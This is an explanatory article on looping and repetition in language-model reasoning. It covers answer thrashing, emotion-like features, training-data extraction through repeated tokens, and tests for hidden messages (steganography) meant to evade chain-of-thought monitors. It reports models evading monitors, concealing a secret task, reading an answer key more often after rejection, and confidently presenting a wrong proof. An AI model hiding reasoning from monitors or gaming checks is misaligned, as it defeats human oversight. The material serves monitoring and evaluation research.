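As with other repeated tokens, OpenAI could test whether a repeated string has a function by stopping o3's chains of thought just after it and letting the model continue with the string kept, deleted or replaced with neutral text. If accuracy were the same in all three cases, the string would probably have no function.

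Jozdien noted that deletion forces the model to continue from text unlike its usual reasoning, which alone could lower accuracy. OpenAI could avoid this by rewinding o3 to just before a string and sampling many continuations. Some would begin with an odd word and some would not. Because the preceding text would be identical, only random sampling would separate the two groups. If both groups solved the problem equally often, starting the string would have made no difference to accuracy.

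The grammatical uses of "overshadow" need a different test. An experimenter could replace the word with "takes priority over" in some copies and with an unrelated verb in others. If only the unrelated verb changed the model's decisions, those decisions would depend on the word's meaning.

Outside researchers cannot easily run these experiments, because OpenAI normally shows users only summaries of o3's reasoning. They could use an open model that repeats odd words in the same way, but Schoen reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b does not.

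### Do later models still do this?

GPT-5 used much of the same vocabulary, but it may have learned the words from o3's reasoning during training, as 1a3orn suspects. The overlap therefore isn't independent evidence that the words are useful. For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR examined 81 transcripts and again found non-standard language, including the phrase "code illusions" in a passage about possibly invalid programs. METR found limited evidence that such language had become rarer, but considered the sample too small for confident conclusions.

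GPT-5.3-Codex had a different oddity: it sometimes used non-Latin scripts in its reasoning. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026) quotes a finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that these scripts made up 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense in their sentences, and that they were more common when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. Schoen describes the reasoning of newer models in the GPT-5 family as much closer to ordinary English, and suspects that OpenAI trained them to reason that way.

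The published findings on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, concern hidden reasoning more than strange vocabulary. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports no evidence of steganography, the hiding of a message in ordinary-looking text, although the model could evade monitors when told to. This does not establish whether o3's odd words persist in Astra. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Even if the odd words have disappeared, the reasoning is not necessarily easier to monitor.

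## What can a loop reveal about the model that produced it?

A loop that carries no message can still be evidence about the model, its training or its task. In one training transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that a triangle had an area of 24 cm², then wrote that the answer was 48. It flagged the mistake and tried to correct it, but kept writing 48. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", and later suggested that a demon had possessed it. It finally derived 24 again, but gave 48 as its answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model, calls this behaviour answer thrashing.

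### Why the model kept writing 48

Anthropic often saw answer thrashing on problems where the answer key used in training was wrong. In this case, the key gave 48, so training had rewarded the model for writing 48. The model had apparently memorised that answer, which conflicted with the result of its own correct working.

Two analyses of the model's internal activity support this explanation. The first used an attribution graph, which traces an output back through the features that contributed to it. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that tends to appear with a particular concept or promote a particular output. The graph traced the answer "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was reading the problem. The second analysis used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's internal activity in words. For a token in the problem statement, the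 oracle produced descriptions such as "the standard answer is 48".

The "say 48" feature was active before the model had written anything, so the tendency cannot have started with the model writing 48 once by chance and its copying heads repeating it. Copying may still have strengthened the tendency later. The oracle is also unlikely to have solved the problem itself, since a correct solution would have given 24.

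This evidence comes from one transcript, and Anthropic does not report switching the "say 48" feature off to see whether the thrashing stopped. Two further tests would help show whether the model had memorised the answer. If it had, it should tend to say 48 when it has to answer without written reasoning. Changing the numbers in the problem should also weaken that tendency, provided the model no longer recognises the problem.

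### Similar behaviour with other causes

Two months later, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic revised its explanation and suggested that memorised sequences of any kind can cause thrashing. Wrong answer keys did not explain every case, because thrashing also occurred on things like variable names in code. *Answer Thrashing*, a web page that summarises the card, gives an example in which the model tried to write "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but kept producing "UseFieldNameByDefault". In most cases the model recovered, but occasionally it stopped and returned an empty answer.

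Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6's. Such a rare behaviour can still be useful evidence of a wrong answer key. Suppose that 1% of problems have wrong keys, and that thrashing occurs in 0.5% of responses to those problems and 0.005% of responses to the rest. Thrashing would then occur in about 0.01% of all responses, and about half of those responses would be to problems with wrong keys. A developer who checked the problems that produced thrashing would find wrong keys about 50 times as often as one who checked problems at random. The absence of thrashing in a response would be almost no evidence that the key was right.

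A model can also alternate between answers because the problem is ambiguous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a probability problem for which the model found two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5, and switched between them 30 times before settling on one. Counting the switches alone would not distinguish this case from the triangle problem, where the working consistently supported 24 while the written answer kept returning to 48.

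The card for Opus 5 reports a broader behaviour, in which the model commits to an answer and then changes it at least ten times. The rate never exceeded 4% during the later stages of Opus 5's training, but it exceeded 10% early in the same stages for Opus 4.8. These rates are not comparable with the 0.01% for thrashing because they include sustained indecision from any cause.

### What do the panic and frustration features show?

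Anthropic also found emotion-related features in Opus 4.6's thrashing transcripts, including one that represented panic and anxiety and another related to self-critical remarks about errors. A frustration feature was active in some of the transcripts, and also when the model got stuck on an integral and every method led back to the equation I = I. The model called this "ANOTHER TAUTOLOGY!!" and then "amazing".

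Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most and the words it promotes, so a panic feature might simply respond to capital letters and exclamations, which are common in the thrashing transcripts. But the same feature was active in many long chains of thought that expressed no distress, so panicked wording cannot be the whole explanation. The feature might respond to difficulty, repeated failure or something else common to long chains of thought.

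Anthropic estimates that the panic feature was active in about 0.5% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. Based on the Mythos Preview figures, thrashing occurred in roughly 0.03% of Opus 4.6's transcripts. Even if the feature was active in all of those transcripts, only about one in fifteen of the episodes with the feature active would involve thrashing, so the feature is not a specific sign of it.

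Anthropic averaged the activity of emotion-related patterns over 40 cases of thrashing in Mythos Preview. Patterns for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing and returned to normal when it recovered. Patterns for "safe", "content" and "calm" did the opposite. The timing suggests that these changes were more likely a response to the error than its cause. However, the model's language also became angry during these episodes, so the patterns may partly reflect its wording. Measuring these patterns on transcripts with the same errors but neutral language would help separate the effect of the error from that of the wording.

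These findings show that the model's activity included patterns associated with emotional language, but not whether the model experienced anything. A system could use such patterns to predict text or choose its next step without feeling anything. The absence of distressed language doesn't settle the question either, since the panic feature could be active without it. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether the concept of welfare applies to its models at all.

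When Anthropic interviewed Opus 4.6 about its welfare, one instance of the model said that thrashing "would be a candidate for genuinely bad experience" because the model's own computation was being overridden. This is weak evidence, because a model trained on human writing can produce a plausible argument about suffering whether or not it suffers. In some of the interviews, Anthropic had shared drafts of the system card or its published constitution for Claude, so the model's answers may not have been independent of Anthropic's views.

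Researchers can study the effects of such states without first settling whether models are conscious. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses "functional welfare" for welfare-like behaviour that varies with a model's representation of how well it is achieving its goals. The paper proposes three tests for attributing such a state: several measures should agree, the state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it, and a model fine-tuned to change the state should still differ from the original when both receive the same conversation history.

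The published evidence on thrashing meets the first test only in part. The words and the internal patterns agree, but the two are not independent if the patterns respond to the words. The average over 40 cases does not bear on the other two tests.

Jhaveri and colleagues applied their tests to Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. Rejecting the model's answers was enough to raise its frustration on several measures and make it more likely to break rules. For example, it read an answer key 38 percentage points more often. A simpler explanation is that repeated rejection was evidence that the model's methods were failing, which would make looking up the answer more attractive even without any emotion-like state.

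The researchers also note that naturally arising states have weaker effects than those experimenters create by directly changing a model's internal activity. In one study they discuss, directly changing activity along a "pain direction" raised the share of harmful choices from 0–4% to 25–75%. When the context alone increased activity along that direction, the model never chose the harmful option. Such interventions therefore may not show what the weaker activity during an ordinary loop does.

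Experiments on distressed replies need a control for wording. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) examines Gemma's distressed replies to repeated rejection. The researchers cut off the replies where the emotional language began and had another model rephrase them, changing "incredibly frustrated with myself" to "extremely annoyed with myself" in one case. This helps separate the effect of Gemma's own phrasing from that of meaning and tone. It cannot separate the effect of emotional language from that of repeated failure, because the researchers told the other model to keep the same tone.

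### Loops that point to a faulty task

Some loops reveal more about the task than about the model. In one case in the Mythos Preview card, a tool for running commands returned no output, and the model made 847 attempts to work around this, using increasingly unusual methods. Anthropic found that activity associated with "frustrated" peaked early, while activity associated with "desperate" built up gradually. The model also wrote code comments such as "This is getting desperate", which may have contributed to the later rise.

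The broken tool is enough to explain why the attempts kept failing, but not why the model continued for so long instead of reporting the fault. The loop therefore also reveals a weakness in how the model decides when to stop. Restoring the tool would test whether it caused the failures. Running other models with the same broken tool would show how specific the persistence is to Mythos Preview.

In another case, the task was to prove an inequality that could not be proved as stated. The model returned 56 times to an approach that covered only a trivial special case, and eventually it confidently presented an incorrect proof. The "desperate" activity fell when the model first settled on the special case and rose again when it briefly expressed doubt that this would work. A fall in this activity therefore did not mean the model had solved the problem.

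Models often loop on hard problems, so repeated failure alone does not show that a task is impossible. But Anthropic sometimes used signs of negative emotion to find and fix poorly framed training tasks. Developers can do this whether or not the model feels anything, because they can check the task directly.

### Repeated phrases as a mark of the model family

The content of a loop can also help identify the model that wrote it. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) generated 256,000 texts with 16 open models from four families. They used short prompts with no particular topic and left out the chat template, the formatting that normally marks the user's and assistant's turns. They counted a text as degenerate if a phrase of at least 10 characters appeared at least five times in a row and the repeated part made up at least 5% of the output.

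By this definition, 6.8% of all the texts were degenerate. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. The repeated phrases also differed between families:

| Family | Average phrase length, in characters | Degenerate texts with polite phrases | Degenerate texts with answer phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 250 | 27.8% | 6.1% |
| Llama | 218 | 14.6% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 143 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
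| GPT-OSS | 42 | 26.9% | under 0.01% |

Qwen and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models repeated polite phrases, such as "let me know" and "best regards", about equally often. Two-thirds of the Qwen texts with these repetitions contained emojis, but none of the GPT-OSS texts did. Three short patterns, mostly formatting marks, made up 59.5% of GPT-OSS's repeated phrases. The same patterns appeared in 0.1% of Qwen's outputs and in none from Llama or DeepSeek.

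Kwon and Zou argue that such patterns reflect systematic behaviour rather than random errors in generation. The differences between model families are large, but some may have simple causes. More than half of GPT-OSS's texts were about programming or mathematics, which would give it more opportunities to repeat code formatting. A family that writes shorter texts has fewer chances to start looping. The families may also differ in their mix of model sizes, and smaller models often loop more. Comparing models of similar size on texts of similar length and subject would show how much of the difference remains.

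The settings also affect looping. All the models used a temperature of 1 and a top-p threshold of 0.9. Such a threshold can keep a model from leaving a loop, which may help explain why more than 96% of the degenerate texts continued to the length limit. Without a chat template, a model may also write another polite closing instead of stopping after the first. The 10.3% for Qwen therefore does not estimate how often its models loop in ordinary conversations.

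Some repeated text may also reveal what a model learned from. One DeepSeek output contained a mathematics question and solution in a format for sharing ChatGPT conversations. Kwon and Zou point out that the model may have reproduced a training example or invented one in a familiar format. They estimate that 0.78% of Llama's degenerate texts and 0.35% of Qwen's contained links to personal social media accounts or email addresses. Many of the links they checked did not work, but one Llama text contained links to real Facebook and Instagram accounts.

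A working link to an obscure account is better evidence of memorisation than a familiar format, because a model is unlikely to guess it. Confirming memorisation would still require searching the training data. The number of repetitions adds no further evidence, since a loop can repeat an invented address as easily as a real one.

### Why long runs of one token can disrupt a model

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that long runs of a repeated token could make ChatGPT abandon its usual behaviour and reproduce memorised training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the disruption to attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in a text, that receives a disproportionate share of the model's attention. Sinks appear to help models write fluently.

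In Llama 2, the model that the team studied most closely, a sink forms in two stages. Attention heads in the first layer attend mostly to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can only attend to itself, and this marks it as the first. One or two neurons in an early layer then greatly increase the size of the token's internal state, and later layers give it a large share of their attention.

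A long run of one token interferes with the first stage. When nearly all the earlier tokens are identical to the current one, attending to them has almost the same effect as attending only to the current token. Yona and colleagues proved that, as the run grows, the model's internal state at the last copy becomes indistinguishable from its state for that token alone. The model then treats many of the copies as if each were the first token, which disrupts its normal processing.

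The team confirmed part of this account by switching off the neurons responsible, which greatly reduced the unusually large internal states. Holding one neuron at its normal value for every token after the first also prevented the disruption in the examples they tried. It changed three models' scores on five standard tests by less than two percentage points.

The runs that produced sinks were much longer than the 100 or 200 copies used to measure self-reinforcement, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. Some tokens did not create sinks in Llama 2.

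Yona and colleagues say they do not know how attention sinks cause a model to release training data. Their example of possible leakage is also weak. After a run of repeated tokens, Pythia-12B described the steps of 3D printing in wording similar but not identical to that of a website in its training data. A model could write such a description from general knowledge. A long exact match with distinctive text would be much stronger evidence that the model had memorised the source.

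### When one observer sees distress and another sees noise

Observers can also disagree about what repetition reveals. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) paired AI agents on a shared forum. One agent worked on a programming task while the other struggled with a very hard proof and posted about it. The researchers counted how often the first agent comforted or praised the second, and how often it offered to help.

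When Grok 4.3 had the proof, it sent 6,730 messages across 80 sessions with four other models, or about 84 per session. It received comfort or praise in only one session. In another, according to a summary of its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro considered the posts disruptive "over-sharing" and planned to report them to the operator. Agents offered to help Grok in five of the 80 sessions, including two with Gemini, so the same kind of posting could prompt a complaint or an offer of help, even from the same model.

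Neither response shows what caused the posts. The researchers had told the struggling agent that it had already failed two similar tasks and had asked it to post candidly about how the work was going. Grok may have followed that request too often. To test this, they could remove the request and see whether the posts stopped, or give Grok an easy proof and see whether the number and tone of the posts changed.

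The wording of a single message can greatly affect whether a model replies. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.8 had to choose between finishing its own work and replying to another agent. It replied in 0.7% of cases when the message expressed moderate difficulty and in 94.7% when the agent said it was frustrated and had been stuck for hours. The test did not vary the number of messages, so it can't show whether repetition makes observers less responsive. Sending the same distressed message once in some sessions and 80 times in others would test that.

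Repetition also changes how to interpret Grok's behaviour as the observer. In 100 sessions, it never comforted, praised or offered to help the other agent, but 88.4% of the 37,119 messages it sent in that role were exact duplicates. In one session, it posted the word "idle" 62 times, paused, and then posted it again. Cassel and colleagues conclude that Grok had fallen into a loop and failed to engage, so its record does not show that it was indifferent or chose not to offer comfort. The forum's instructions may have contributed to the loop, because they told agents to keep posting short status updates while active.

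## Can tests for hidden messages tell coded repetition from empty repetition?

The 62 posts of the word "idle" look like a loop, but a coded message could look the same. Researchers have tried to detect steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, by examining the text, rewording it, and comparing how much it helps different readers.

### Comparing a text with innocent text

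The standard illustration of steganography is a story about two prisoners who plan an escape by letter. A warden reads every letter and will move them to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a choice between two explanations. A letter x comes either from the distribution of innocent letters, P_C, or from the distribution of letters with a hidden message, P_S. Relative entropy measures how far apart the two distributions are:

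D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂(P_C(x) ÷ P_S(x))

If the distributions are identical, D is zero and reading the letter gives the warden no advantage over guessing. Otherwise, D limits how reliably the warden can detect a hidden message. A warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner will miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−D).

Suppose half of all innocent status reports contain the line "all clear" once and half contain it twice. A suspected sender writes it once in 25% of reports and twice in 75%. D is then about 0.21 bits, so an observer who has one report and makes no false accusations will miss the sender at least 87% of the time. If the observer accepts a fixed rate of false accusations, the lowest possible miss rate eventually falls by about 13% with each further report. But if the sender matched the innocent frequencies, D would be zero and more reports would not help.

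Cachin warns that these results are only as good as the model of innocent text. A suitably encrypted message looks exactly like random bits, so nobody could detect it in a stream of random bits. But no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

Researchers have no agreed reference for what a language model's reasoning looks like when it contains no hidden message. Anwar and colleagues, in the paper that defines the steganographic gap, point out that building one would be circular, because researchers would first need to know which chains of thought are free of hidden messages. Normal reasoning also differs so much between models, for example in how often they loop, that a reference built from one model could make another model's normal reasoning look suspicious.

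Some researchers instead ask another model whether the reasoning looks suspicious or unreadable. This method can miss messages hidden in text that reads normally, and it can flag odd text that is a harmless product of training. The repeated words in o3's reasoning look odd, but nobody has shown that they carry a message. Anwar and colleagues suggest using statistical checks for initial screening, since they take few resources, and following up with closer tests.

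### The paraphrase test on Claude Opus 4.6

A paraphrase test, which checks whether an effect depends on a text's exact wording, needs no reference. Anthropic applied one to Claude Opus 4.6, whose reasoning appeared consistently readable, to find out whether the model also relied on information in details such as word choice or punctuation. The test had four steps:

1. Anthropic collected 11,000 mathematics transcripts that an earlier version of Opus 4.6 had produced during reinforcement learning. All of them included written reasoning, and none involved tools.
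2. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reworded the reasoning.
3. Anthropic fine-tuned two copies of Opus 4.6's base model, one on the original reasoning and one on the reworded version.
4. Both copies attempted the AIME 2025 problems 16 times each at a temperature of 1.

If the model had been storing useful information in its exact wording, the rewording should have erased most of it, and the copy trained on the reworded text should have done worse, but the two scores were very similar. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information Opus 4.6 uses in its mathematical reasoning.

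Each score comes from 480 attempts at the 30 problems in AIME 2025. Chance alone could produce a difference of a few percentage points, so the test could miss a small effect. Anthropic also ran the test on a version saved before the final one, but expects similar results for the released model because encoded reasoning would probably emerge gradually and most of the reinforcement learning was already done.

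Even a clear pass on a paraphrase test would not show that the written reasoning is complete, since the test cannot detect thoughts that a model never writes down. In another of Anthropic's experiments, models had to carry out a secret second task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.6 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5.

The result may not hold for later models either. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, was among the best models it had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning. Anthropic considered this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

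### What a paraphrase can leave behind

Anwar and colleagues argue that both possible outcomes of this test are ambiguous. If the two copies score about the same, there may have been no code, the code may have survived the rewording and reached both copies, or the copies may have seen too few examples to learn it. If the copy trained on reworded text does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code or damaged the argument.

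To test how well rewording removes codes, the team planted six of them in summaries of loan applications. Two used formatting, two used wording, and two used the meaning of the summary. In this artificial data set, one fact about the applicant determined the correct decision. Readers who didn't know that fact could be right only about 70% of the time, while a model trained to read the code was right every time. The table shows how often the trained model was still right after another model reworded the summaries.

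| Location of the code | After gentle rewording | After aggressive rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting, code A | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting, code B | 96% | 74% |
| Wording, code A | 84% | 38% |
| Wording, code B | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning, code A | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning, code B | 100% | 100% |

Gentle rewording fully disrupted only one of the six codes. Aggressive rewording disrupted all four that used formatting or wording, but barely affected the two that used meaning. A faithful paraphrase preserves the meaning, so it also preserves any code that depends on it.

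Aggressive rewording also damaged the content. A judge model found errors or omissions in 16% of the aggressively reworded summaries, compared with 3% of the gently reworded ones. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses, which made them twelve times as large. The team then reworded summaries that contained no code, and a model's accuracy on applications it should have rejected fell from 67% to 59%. A drop in accuracy after heavy rewording therefore does not by itself show that the original contained a code.

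These results do not show that a code survived in Anthropic's test. The researchers planted their codes deliberately, and codes that emerge during training may be less distinct and easier to disrupt. Mathematical reasoning probably leaves less room than a loan summary for codes based on meaning. The gentle paraphraser followed instructions adapted from an earlier Anthropic experiment, but Anthropic had changed its instructions for Opus 4.6 so that the paraphraser copied fewer long passages.

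*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) found that current models learn to reason covertly much less readily than they learn to pass on a hidden message, although some can manage an easy version of covert reasoning. Nobody has yet observed covert reasoning in a production model.

### Measuring who benefits from a text

Researchers can measure the steganographic gap without removing a code from the text. The gap is the difference between how much the text helps a suspected reader, which may know a code, and how much it helps a similar reader that does not know the code. When researchers study a model's chain of thought, the suspected reader is usually that model.

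Both readers attempt a task with and without the text. The usable information for each is the improvement in U, the best average score that the reader can reach:

I = U(with the text) − U(without the text)

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers' improvements:

Δ = I(suspected) − I(comparison)

Suppose a chain of thought raises the suspected reader's accuracy from 40% to 70% and the comparison reader's from 40% to 45%. The improvements are 30 and 5 percentage points, so the gap is 25 points. Dividing the gap by the suspected reader's improvement gives the normalised gap:

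Δ ÷ I(suspected) = 25 ÷ 30 = 0.83

In other words, the comparison reader misses 83% of the benefit that the suspected reader gets.

The formula uses each reader's improvement because the readers may differ in ability before they see the text. If the comparison reader had started at 60% and reached 65%, the gap in improvement would still be 25 points, although the final scores would differ by only five.

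Because the gap combines four measured scores, estimating it precisely takes a fairly large sample. If each accuracy in the first example came from a separate set of 100 problems, the gap's 95% margin of error would be about 19 points. With sets of 1,000 problems, it would be about 6 points. Giving both readers the same problems would usually reduce the error further.

The table applies the formula to four invented texts:

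| Text | Suspected reader | Comparison reader | Gap | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded reasoning | 40% → 70% | 40% → 45% | 25 points | 0.83 |
| Empty loop | 40% → 40% | 40% → 40% | 0 | Undefined |
| Filler that helps both | 40% → 50% | 40% → 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Readable list that helps both | 40% → 70% | 40% → 70% | 0 | 0 |

A text can therefore have a gap of zero without being empty. The filler is useful because it gives both readers room to compute, and the list is useful because both can understand it. Only the two readers' separate improvements distinguish these texts from the empty loop. The normalised gap is undefined for the loop, because the formula would divide zero by zero, and it becomes unreliable when the suspected reader's improvement is close to zero.

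### What the experiments found

Current models have only a limited ability to hide their reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues created artificial cases in which they controlled what each reader could understand. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-14B acted as both readers. The suspected reader received ordinary reasoning, while the comparison reader received a copy with some words disguised. As the researchers disguised more words, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1.

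Another experiment used models that the team had trained to follow a series of coin flips in private codewords. When a model used four codewords, the normalised gap was 0.92 if the comparison reader knew none of them and 0.29 if it knew two. When a different model used two codewords and the comparison reader knew neither, the gap was 0.70. In the last two cases, two codewords were unfamiliar to the comparison reader, but the gaps were very different. Researchers therefore have to measure how much a reader understands, because they cannot infer it from the number of codewords the reader knows.

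Giving the comparison reader more time to reason about the text reduced the gap, and the reader worked out the codewords more often. The team also trained a paraphraser to reduce the gap without changing the suspected reader's answers. The paraphraser almost eliminated the gap by translating the reasoning into text that was clearer to the comparison reader.

The method also detected all six codes in the loan summaries, including the two that survived both kinds of rewording. For this test, the team compared only the readers' accuracy with the summaries. The suspected reader scored 27 to 52 points higher.

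A consistent signal in a text may not produce a gap if any capable model can read it, as was the case with tone in a related experiment. The team trained a model to write loan summaries whose tone indicated the decision. Both the trained model and an untrained version of it then predicted decisions from these summaries with about 88% accuracy. The untrained version had started at about 66% and the trained model at 77%, so the untrained version improved twice as much, giving a normalised gap of −1.

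### Choosing the comparison reader and the task

A weak comparison reader can make ordinary text look like a code, because it gains less from the text for reasons unrelated to secrecy. It can also have the opposite effect. In the experiment with disguised words, a comparison model with only 3 billion parameters produced negative gaps when most of the words were still readable. It started from lower scores than the suspected reader and gained more from the same reasoning.

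An unfamiliar style can also distort the gap. With one of the loan codes that used formatting, the comparison reader was right only 48% of the time, partly because the summaries were longer and more analytical than those in its training. Its accuracy rose to 65% when the researchers told it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, so about 17 points of the original 52-point gap came from the unfamiliar style rather than the code.

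A less capable model can be a better comparison reader than a more capable one. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write in a cipher, comparison readers based on GPT-4.1 recovered more of the hidden content than readers based on GPT-5. The team suggests that models from the same family may share tendencies that help them read each other's text, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards interfered.

A positive result is more convincing if the test uses several comparison readers of different abilities, especially if the gap persists with the strongest readers. Even a persistent gap does not show that the writer intended to hide anything. People can serve as the comparison readers when the question is whether people can follow a model's reasoning.

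The result also depends on the task. In one experiment, the researchers disguised the words in a chain of thought but left the numbers readable. The gap between the two readers stayed close to zero when they had to answer the original question, since the numbers were enough. But it rose sharply with the share of disguised words when they had to tell whether the reasoning mentioned being under evaluation, so testing only the answers would have led to the wrong conclusion that nothing was hidden.

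The gap measures how useful hidden information is for the chosen task, not how much there is, so one hidden bit that settles a decision can produce a large gap. A long message about something else produces none, which is why Anwar and colleagues recommend a set of tasks that reflect specific dangers. The method would also miss a message that influences a model only after the test.

Finally, the definition uses the best score each reader can reach, but researchers can only measure the scores their prompts bring out. They may report a code that isn't there if they underestimate the comparison reader, or miss a real one if they underestimate the suspected reader.

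### What this means for repeated text

None of these experiments involved long runs of repeated text, so any conclusion about such runs is an inference from their results, not a published finding.

A paraphraser might replace a run of 20 identical sentences with a single sentence, which removes both the count and the extra tokens the model could use for computation. It might instead reword each sentence separately, leaving both largely intact. Researchers would need to compare run lengths before and after paraphrasing to know what they had tested.

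Suppose that shortening the runs lowers accuracy from 70% to 55%. The usual control would replace the repeats with an equal number of neutral tokens. This keeps the room to compute, but it may also keep the message, because a reader could still use the length of the run. A better control here would give every problem a run of the same length, such as 20 copies, so that the length could not carry a message.

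| Change to the runs | If the count carries a message | If the run gives room to compute | If the run is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten every run to one copy | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | No change |
| Replace each run with neutral tokens of equal length | Accuracy may not fall | Little change | No change |
| Give every problem 20 copies | Accuracy falls | Little change | No change |

If accuracy were 68% with 20 copies for every problem, 13 of the 15 lost points would come from the room to compute, and at most about two from the count. But a model might write longer runs on harder problems because they require more room, and 20 copies could then be too few. Repeating the test with a larger fixed number of copies would check this.

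A test like the one on Opus 4.6 would need a third copy of the model, trained on reasoning with runs of constant length, and enough transcripts with long repeats. Anthropic does not report how many of its 11,000 transcripts contained them. If answer thrashing occurred at the 0.03% rate estimated for Opus 4.6's training, only about three transcripts would have included it. The similar AIME scores therefore provide almost no evidence about whether such rare repetition carries a message.

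Paraphrasing could also improve a model's answers by breaking a verbatim loop. Once the copies differ, they reinforce one another less strongly, and the model may stop repeating itself. Such an improvement would be evidence that the repetition was harmful, but it would not rule out a hidden message in the original run.

The steganographic gap can make filler look like a code, because some models gain more from filler than others. In Baherwani and colleagues' multiplication test, counting filler raised DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy by 7 points and lowered Qwen3-235B's by 1. If DeepSeek were the suspected reader and Qwen the comparison reader, the gap would be 8 points, even though the count was the same for every problem and so could not carry a message about any of them. Researchers could detect this error by swapping the runs between problems. If the gap stayed the same, the runs probably carried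 no information about the individual problems.

Poor counting could also produce a misleading gap. Llama-3.2-1B could not report how often a word was repeated, so as a comparison reader it would miss a message that depended on the number of repeats, even if the message were openly explained. Researchers could tell it the number of copies. If the gap then disappeared, poor counting was the only cause. A remaining gap would be better evidence of a code, because the comparison reader had been given the count and still could not use it as well as the suspected reader.

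## What should evaluators and monitors do with repetition?

Most people who come across a loop don't have the resources to test it for hidden content, but they still have to decide how to handle it. An evaluator running a benchmark has to score a response that never finished. A monitor, meaning a person or program that watches a model for mistakes and misconduct, has to decide whether to examine the loop more closely.

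### How a loop becomes a wrong answer

A typical benchmark program looks for a marked final answer in each response and compares it with the answer key. A model that loops in the middle of its reasoning reaches the token limit without giving a final answer, so the program scores the response as wrong, no matter how close the model was to the solution.

The Phi-4 reasoning models often give an answer and then start looping. The score for such a response depends on the scoring program. A program that accepts any marked answer gives full credit, while one that accepts only responses that ended normally gives none. Evaluators should read a few looping responses before they trust the score.

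Greedy decoding makes benchmark results easier to reproduce, but it also makes loops more likely. Pipis and colleagues note that the download pages for models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B recommend a higher temperature. A greedy score for one of these models therefore partly reflects a setting that its developers advise against.

An evaluator can find out how much of the failure comes from the model and how much from the settings by rerunning the looping problems with the developer's recommended settings. If the model now answers correctly, the original settings caused those failures. If it finishes but answers incorrectly, it would probably have failed those problems anyway. If it still loops, users will see the same loops, and the score should count them as failures.

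Raising the token limit helps a slow response finish, but it doesn't help one stuck in an endless loop. Zheng and colleagues allowed most models 32,768 tokens, counted every response that reached the limit as truncated, and averaged most results over three runs. Heavily compressed versions of Qwen3-1.7B often ran out of tokens on questions that the uncompressed model finished within the same limit, so the compression must explain the difference. Some other compressed models had a limit of only 8,192 tokens, which makes their scores harder to compare with the others.

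### Is the score 60% or 75%?

Suppose an evaluator runs a model once on each of 100 problems. The model loops until it reaches the output limit on 20 of them and answers 60 of the other 80 correctly. Its score is 60% (60/100) if the evaluator counts the loops as wrong and 75% (60/80) if the evaluator leaves them out.

A user who wants to know how often this model gives a right answer at these settings needs the 60%. The 75% is its accuracy when it finishes. Without looping, the model could have scored anywhere from 60%, if it had failed all 20 looping problems anyway, to 80%, if it had solved them all. Using 75% as an estimate of that score assumes that the model would have solved the looping problems as often as the others.

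That assumption is doubtful because most of the models that Pipis and colleagues tested looped more on hard problems. Suppose 50 of the 100 problems are easy and 50 are hard, and all 20 loops fall on hard ones. The model solves 45 of the easy problems and 15 of the 30 hard problems that it finishes. Leaving out the loops leaves 50 easy problems and only 30 hard ones, so the easy problems count for more than they did in the full test. Weighting the two groups equally gives a score of (90% + 50%)/2, or 70%. Even this may be too high if the model looped on the hardest problems.

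| Way of scoring the same model | Score |
|---|---|
| Loops count as wrong | 60% |
| Loops left out | 75% |
| Loops left out, easy and hard problems weighted equally | 70% |
| One retry after each loop | about 66% |

The figure for retries assumes that every hard problem has the same 40% chance of causing a loop. Of the 20 retries, about 12 would finish and six would be correct. Greedy decoding would normally produce the same loop again, so retries need a different decoding setting.

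Leaving out loops can also reverse a ranking. A second model might solve 45 of the 50 easy problems and loop on every hard one. It would score 45% if loops count as wrong and 90% if they are left out. A third model that also solves 45 easy problems, never loops and solves half of the hard ones would score 70% under both rules, so leaving out loops would put the worse model 20 points ahead.

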